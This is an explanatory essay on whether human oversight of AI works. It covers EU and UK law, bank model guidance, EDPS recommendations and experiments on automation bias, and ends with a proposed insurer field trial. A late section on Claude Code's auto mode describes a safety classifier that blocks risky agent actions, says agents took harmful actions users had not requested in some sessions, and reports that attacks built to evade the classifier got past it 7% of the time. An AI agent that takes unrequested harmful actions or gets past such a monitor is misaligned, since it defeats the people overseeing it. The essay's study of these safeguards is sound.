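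Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read as requiring either effective oversight or only the means to exercise it. Its opening paragraphs require that people can oversee the system "effectively", with the aim of preventing or minimising harm, which suggests that results matter. But its detailed list requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do things such as remain aware of automation bias. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, even if a recruiter then accepts every ranking. Article 26 is harder to satisfy with documents alone, because it requires the overseer to have the necessary competence. The Act does not specify how much competence is necessary or how to measure it.

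### Tests in official guidance and draft standards

AESIA's guide goes further than the law by suggesting that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can test how its staff respond. In the guide's example, an AI system for managing insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose.

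This is similar to planting errors in live work, but AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a forced error in real use could cause a real one. The doctor might therefore be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day. The guide does not set a pass mark, a minimum number of errors or an interval for repeating the test. Its list of technical documents includes manuals that describe the forced-error mode but does not include the results, so a hospital could have every document on the list without knowing how many wrong doses its doctors caught.

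The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the 2026 amendment. Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, will carry more weight, because a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

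The draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, went to public consultation in August 2026. Its contents page lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Separating the two is an improvement on a signed warning, but the testing clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. DIN says the consultation closed on 7 October, and the text may still change.

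The draft is also meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, as BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* explains. A provider could conform by testing its interface on a sample of users, but the recruiter would learn little about her own staff from that test.

### The Uber drivers' case

Courts have already examined the role of human reviewers under data-protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a person was genuinely involved in the decision, so companies have a reason to say that a person was involved.

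In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialists in its risk team in Kraków investigated and made the decision. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side in person.

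Uber had described a review process, but the court wanted to know who the reviewers were and what they had contributed to these particular decisions. Notes on what each reviewer examined and why they concluded that a driver had committed fraud would probably have been better evidence. A log showing that the team had cleared some drivers the software flagged might have helped a little.

Article 22 concerns whether a person was really involved in the decision, and the court did not ask how often the team was right. A reviewer can be qualified, read the whole file, interview the driver and still reach the wrong conclusion. A company could therefore satisfy Article 22 with reviewers who miss many errors.

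### British guidance and bank supervision

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act sets no minimum review time or accuracy, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

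The UK data-protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates that Act, is more practical. Under the guidance, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should weigh that recommendation alongside other information. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. High agreement is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, but does not by itself show that the decisions were solely automated.

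Bank supervisors have dealt with similar questions for longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on statistical models, known as SR 11-7, which shaped bank examinations for years. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on these people's incentives, competence and influence, so a skilled analyst without influence would not have been enough.

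SR 11-7 also told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track their performance. For example, a bank whose loan officers approved applicants the model had rejected would need to know how many of those borrowers repaid. If overrides consistently outperformed the model, the guidance treated this as a sign that the model needed revising. Override outcomes are better evidence of oversight than an override rate, but to find the mistakes its staff accepted, a bank also has to follow up cases where they agreed with the model.

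The guidance addressed challenging models in general, but not whether someone stays attentive while approving hundreds of AI outputs. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports concern among bank leaders that bored staff will miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

### The EDPS on mistaken assumptions

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The analysis describes twelve common assumptions about automated systems and the people overseeing them, and explains why each can be wrong, but it does not interpret the law.

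Several of these assumptions concern evidence that an organisation might offer a regulator, such as a provider's claim that its system explains its recommendations. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. When the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, so providing one does not prove that people can oversee the system.

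Professional experience is not enough either. In another study the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that reviewers with formal authority will use it. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right, or their employer may reward something other than accuracy. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically calculated supposed overpayments to welfare recipients, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. A job description giving those employees the power to stop a notice would have been accurate, but it would have given a false impression of how much oversight took place.

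Employers' goals can also affect which mistakes people correct. The EDPS describes experiments by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fairer recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a problem for the AI Act because one purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to protect fundamental rights.

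To improve oversight, the EDPS recommends that organisations:

- provide stable and fair working conditions, and enough time for each review;
- let staff override the system without fear of consequences;
- investigate the causes of a failure instead of automatically blaming the overseer;
- train people on examples of the system's failures, its limits, and how to regain control.

For tasks that are not urgent, it also suggests asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's, which could provide useful evidence. If a recruiter rates an applicant as strong, sees that the software rated him as weak and then changes her mind, the record shows how the software influenced her, but not whether she was right to change her mind. The procedure also takes time, since she has to assess every applicant from scratch.

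Most of these measures create the conditions for good supervision but do not show whether it occurs. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how much people depend on the system. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, whose recommendations police officers followed in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to question the officers' independence, though it acknowledges that the figure may reflect trust in the tool.

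It suggests that a second person review critical decisions, either after the first reviewer or at the same time without knowing the first reviewer's answer. It also recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies, and cites the fictional weapons that airports show to baggage screeners. Of its proposals, these checkpoints come closest to measuring a catch rate.

### Whether one standard could work

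The EDPS wants standard metrics for the performance of human oversight, but also writes that there is "no one-size-fits-all model" for organising it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches to testing compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. Or the organisation could run an empirical test that measures whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs while monitoring the system for a set period.

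The argument for tests is that a checklist can certify oversight that does not work. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify it afterwards as the best one possible. Deloitte could have met a checklist requirement for training in checking AI outputs before it delivered its faulty report to the Australian government.

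One argument against a single test is that a good one is expensive, because it requires people who know how to design experiments. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Results may not transfer between jobs, since someone overseeing self-driving vehicles has to stay vigilant for hours, while someone overseeing a hiring system may need training in ethical reasoning. In hiring, people may also disagree about whether a ranking was unfair, and definitions of fairness can conflict, so somebody has to decide which outputs were wrong before an examiner can calculate a catch rate.

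Lawyers at the seminar that produced *Challenges of Human Oversight* add that deciding how much oversight is enough always involves a value judgement. Testing can show that reviewers catch 80% of errors, for example, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is good enough.

This is a strong argument against a universal pass mark and a weaker one against testing. Suppose an organisation decides what share of outputs may go out wrong. Rearranging the formula for the escaped-error rate then gives the catch rate it needs:

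minimum catch rate = 1 − (tolerated escaped-error rate ÷ AI's error rate)

If an organisation tolerates 10 escaped errors per 1,000 outputs, its staff must catch 80% of errors when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 95% when it is wrong 20% of the time. A hospital checking insulin doses would tolerate far fewer escaped errors and need a higher catch rate for the same AI. The required catch rate would differ between organisations, but a regulator could still require all of them to measure catch rates and false-alarm rates in the same way, and to report how many errors their tests included.

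Cost is a more serious obstacle for small firms. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by using a checklist first and testing only where its results are unclear. Providers could also reduce the cost by supplying realistic wrong outputs with their software, as AESIA's forced-error mode would allow, so that a recruiter with three employees would not have to invent her own. For contested questions such as fairness, she could test reviewers only on clear mistakes, such as a ranking that does not account for a qualification stated in the application, and have them discuss the arguable cases.

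A regulator could also require organisations to set and explain their pass mark before they see their staff's results. The recruiter would then find it harder to decide that 40% is enough after learning that her reviewers catch 40% of errors.

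## Whether people can be made reliable supervisors of AI

A required catch rate is useful only if staff can reach it. Suppose the recruiter requires her reviewers to catch 80% of the AI's mistakes, and they keep catching 40%. She could give them more time, better training and a stronger reason to check, or stop relying on them and find another safeguard. Researchers disagree about which is wiser because they disagree about why people miss so many of an AI system's mistakes.

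### Two explanations for poor checking

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that neither training them nor having them decide before they see the algorithm's output reliably fixes this.

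Green also thinks the requirement does harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a caseworker will catch its errors, and when she doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame her. He would replace the requirement with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human checking it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead.

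Experiments can test whether people catch errors, but they cannot settle the argument about blame. Even if caseworkers caught 90% of an algorithm's mistakes, their agency could still hold them responsible for the other 10%.

The opposing view is that most checking jobs are badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts an account in which an overseer needs knowledge, the power to intervene, control over her own behaviour (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer can influence all four.

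Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. If people missed many grading errors under those conditions, that would be weak evidence about what they could do with enough time.

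Green has also criticised overseers' working conditions. According to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he told the Financial Times that people overseeing algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have tight schedules and many cases to review. The main disagreement is over how much better people would do if employers gave them more time and fewer cases.

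### Doctors with a failing AI

A supervisor matters most when a system that used to work starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated this with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They were told the AI was 96% accurate, but its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

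The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so the physicians caught 58% of those errors, and they could have caught 50% by guessing.

Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so the researchers could measure their unaided performance. That performance hardly changed as the AI got worse, so the recordings were not getting harder. With the AI's help, the physicians did worse than the AI alone on the first ten recordings, and worse than unaided physicians on the other 30.

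Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Those who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before.

This looks bad for human oversight, but deferring to the AI was partly a sensible response to false information. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, then whenever they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are:

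(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1

A doctor who trusted the advertised figure should therefore usually have deferred to the AI. A hospital could help by telling its doctors how the AI has performed recently, rather than how it performed in a test before purchase.

The experiment was also artificial. The AI went from good to useless within 40 recordings, and the physicians had no patient to examine. In the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they cannot tell how much of the final result came from the mismatch. A real fault might be subtler and last for months, which would probably make it harder to notice.

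### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Doctors may miss an AI's errors because heart sounds are hard to interpret. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed most of this difficulty by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

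The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong. A student with four correct answers deserved an 8 and a student with one deserved a 2, so a teacher who left the suggestion unchanged was three points off.

| Fair grade | Average remaining error, "colleague" | Average remaining error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the suggested 5 was too harsh) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 (the suggested 5 was too lenient) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

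When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given the grade. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.50. When the grade was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The teachers' ratings of the grader give this some support, but they rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

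The difference between labelling the grade as an AI's and as a colleague's was smaller than the error teachers left in place under either label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade still left nearly half of the three-point error in place, on average, although the correct answers were marked for them. Some of this may reflect their own ideas about how to grade, and no real pupil was affected. Still, much of the problem seems to be that people stay close to any suggestion they are given, so replacing the AI with a junior colleague would not remove it.

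AI advice can also introduce a bias that people would not otherwise show. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants choosing between job applicants showed little bias without AI advice, but followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time.

### The errors that ordinary people do catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a blanket claim that people cannot check AI. The researchers asked 2,784 people to verify figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Participants saw ten tables after a short tutorial. The results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

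| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

Members of the public, paid a couple of pounds to work online, caught about four in five of the errors they could find by comparing the figure with the table. They did much worse when they had to understand the accounting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular rule, and only 21% accepted it.

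These catch rates are probably higher than the same people would achieve in an office. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The session was also short, with an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. But the same people caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another in the same session, so the kind of error evidently makes a large difference.

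Beck and colleagues also surveyed 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts because they let fewer errors through, although they also tended to reject more correct figures. Among teachers, the extra deference to a harsh AI grade was clearest in those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance. The most enthusiastic users, whom an adoption programme might pick as "champions", may therefore not be its best checkers.

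### Experience and training

If people miss errors that require expertise, experienced staff ought to catch more of them. The mammogram experiment described by the European Data Protection Supervisor offers a direct test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that its 27 radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
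|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to be right, but they still followed the AI or made some other mistake more than half the time. As in the heart-sound experiment, they had good reason to trust the AI, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. Experience made no detectable difference among the physicians classifying heart sounds, but with only 48 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

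Warnings about AI errors have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment in which 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes some errors is easier than finding the particular letter that contains one. The Pakistani doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained mistakes.

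Megalokonomou argues that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, and the researchers are developing a course on this. For the emissions tables, a course on the accounting rules might be more promising, since people already caught most errors that did not depend on those rules. Beck and colleagues did not test this, but the insurer could do so cheaply by finding out which planted errors its staff miss most, teaching the relevant policy rules to half the staff, and comparing the two groups' catch rates the following quarter.

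### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The physicians who decided before seeing the AI's answer scored 52% on the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, while the others scored 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had expected deciding first to help. It is a popular remedy because it makes people examine the case for themselves.

With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for the effect of answering first runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. The difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that answering first makes people worse, but a large benefit in that situation looks unlikely.

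The remedy may have failed because the physicians could still change their answers. They had often reached the right answer themselves, then gave it up when a supposedly 96% accurate system disagreed. A hospital could instead send each disagreement to a second doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the AI. This would cost more, but neither doctor could resolve the disagreement by deferring to the AI.

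Answering first also takes time. If a reviewer at the insurer drafted each letter herself, she would save no time. But she could work out the correct payout from the customer's file before opening the draft, which takes less time and covers the most expensive kind of mistake.

### Accountability, bonuses and extra effort

Managers often suspect that staff would check AI output more carefully if they had to answer for the result. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments on this with 1,370 people, who played roles such as marketing assistant or customer-service agent. In one, participants reviewed four AI-written social-media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate, one wrongly said the shop was open 24 hours a day, and one wrongly promised free delivery on every order. Some participants had to verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager.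 Others had to do only a basic check, and no manager would look at the posts.

People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and complacent people were more likely to accept the two false posts. Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted false posts, only an indirect link through complacency. The analysis also relied on how accountable people felt, not on the instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, in which case telling careless colleagues they are accountable might change little.

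The other experiments suggest when accountability matters most. In a task about refunds, accountability was clearly linked with complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants also had several other urgent jobs. In a task about warranty claims, complacent people were more inclined to accept a wrong AI letter if their employer judged them on following the procedure, but not if it judged them on the result. This is a reason to be wary of checklists. But serious errors may be too rare, or discovered too late, for the insurer to judge a reviewer on results.

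Beck and colleagues offered half of the people checking emissions figures an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but accuracy did not improve. The sum was small and most people had no realistic chance of winning it, so a better bonus might work. Participants may also have been trying as hard as they could already, and no bonus would help someone who does not know the accounting rule.

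The design of the form did affect how readily people objected. Some participants could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to type the correct figure. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% for those who had to type and 66% for the others. In signal detection terms, the extra work mostly changed their threshold for objecting. A company that cares most about missed errors should make objecting as easy as approving and have someone else supply the correction.

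Accountability is also the remedy most open to Green's objection about blame. If the insurer gives a reviewer 15 seconds per letter and then disciplines her for missing a wrong payout, it shifts responsibility to her without improving the checking. It could fairly hold her to account only if it knew, for example from planted errors, that reviewers can catch such mistakes in the time they have.

### Fewer reviews of the right items

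People who can't check 1,000 letters attentively may still be able to check 200. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops preferred to check selectively, for example by concentrating on borderline grades, or by working out where the AI was weak and looking for mistakes there. Faas and colleagues developed 12 recommendations for designing such work, but did not test whether they help people catch a larger share of mistakes.

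Reviewing fewer items has an obvious cost, because nobody catches the errors in the rest. The overall catch rate becomes:

overall catch rate = share of errors among the selected items × catch rate on those items

Suppose the insurer's software can pick out 200 letters that contain 30 of the 50 errors. If staff catch 80% of the errors in those letters, they catch 24, or 48% of the total. That is much better than the 20% that tired staff would catch by checking all 1,000 letters, but worse than the 80% that reviewer A would catch. Selective review makes sense for this insurer only if its staff would catch less than 48% of errors by checking everything, so it needs to measure that first.

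Selection should also make checking easier. Errors would make up 15% of the selected letters instead of 5%, so reviewers would find something more often. At three minutes each, 200 letters would take ten hours to check, while 1,000 would take 50. The insurer could use some of the saved time to check each selected letter more closely.

The hard part is choosing which letters to review. An AI system can be wrong with high confidence, so reviewing only low-confidence drafts could miss the worst errors. It would be safer to also review letters with serious consequences, such as every payout above a certain amount, and a random sample of the rest to find out what the selection misses. The insurer could also use ordinary software to compare each figure with the customer's file, leaving staff to handle questions that require knowledge of the policy.

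### Loss of skill

These remedies assume that reviewers can still do the work themselves. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation would weaken that ability, and a study of colonoscopies gives some evidence that this can happen quickly.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. Afterwards the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage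 points.

If AI caused the fall, doctors who had come to rely on it were missing growths they would previously have found. But the study compared two periods and did not randomise exposure to AI, and other things changed between the periods. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment for age and sex did not cover.

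Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. AI assistance usually raises detection, so either it worked unusually badly at these centres or something else lowered detection in the later period.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight a growth, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be just as dangerous for patients but probably easier to reverse. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, and test everyone on the same recorded examinations every few months.

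Until such studies exist, it is prudent to keep people in practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that forming an independent judgement before seeing the AI's may help to preserve skill, even though it did not help their physicians catch errors. How the AI helps may matter too. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a month-long study in which AI systems that gave direct answers were more likely to make people rely on them. Systems that asked guiding questions were better at teaching people to judge news stories for themselves, though this approach was slower and took more effort. The insurer could have each reviewer write a few letters a week without the AI, which would keep her in practice and show whether she can still write them unaided.

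### Anthropic's automated check

A company that accepts the sceptics' account can stop asking people to do most of the checking. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The user no longer approves each command; an automated classifier examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In October Anthropic announced that it was extending this default to most Claude apps.

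When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. A person is therefore still involved, but mainly when there are signs of trouble.

One could object that two checks are better than one, so Anthropic should have kept the prompts as well. Its trial with 1,053 testers suggests that this would have added little, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The prompts also take up users' time, and Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. (That is a commercial reason to prefer it, and the users who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.)

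Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The classifier makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to evade it. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of them. Green would probably also want someone other than the vendor to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

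Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, even though people did so badly in the trial. The recommendation is reasonable because a programmer who reviews one such change a day knows why it matters and can spend half an hour on it, which is very different from answering her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. But the trial is not evidence that such reviews work, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

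### A trial that could settle the dispute

The physicians, teachers and emissions checkers each took part in a single exercise that affected no real patient, pupil or company. Sceptics can argue that people would do worse after months of routine work, while their opponents can argue that people would do better in a well-designed job. Settling this would take long field trials that measure the share of errors people catch before and after each remedy.

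Several insurers could run one together. For three months, the researchers would plant 40 errors in each reviewer's work to measure her catch rate. They would then assign offices at random to one of five arrangements:

- no change;
- training in the policy rules behind the errors that staff miss most;
- working out the payout before opening the draft;
- justifying a random sample of approvals to a manager;
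- reviewing only selected letters, with more time for each.

The researchers would keep planting errors in every office for at least a year. The offices with no change are necessary because the AI model, the workload and the staff's familiarity with the tests would all change during that time. In the offices reviewing selected letters, the researchers would have to count a planted error as missed if nobody reviewed the letter. They would also run an automated check on the same letters, without acting on its results, to see how many errors it would have caught and how many only people caught.

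If staff catch 60% of planted errors at the start, and the effect of a remedy varies moderately from person to person, such a trial would need about 35 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Assigning whole offices to each group, rather than individuals, would require more reviewers, perhaps twice as many, because people who work together tend to develop similar habits.

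The researchers should measure false alarms as well as catches. They should also test everyone without the AI at the beginning and end of the year, to see whether reviewers are losing the skill they need.

If one of the remedies raised the catch rate from 60% to 85% and kept it there for a year without increasing false alarms, it would be hard to argue that people cannot do this job. If every improvement faded within a few months, or the automated check caught nearly everything that people caught, the insurers would have good reason to follow Anthropic and have staff check only the few letters where a mistake would do the most harm.
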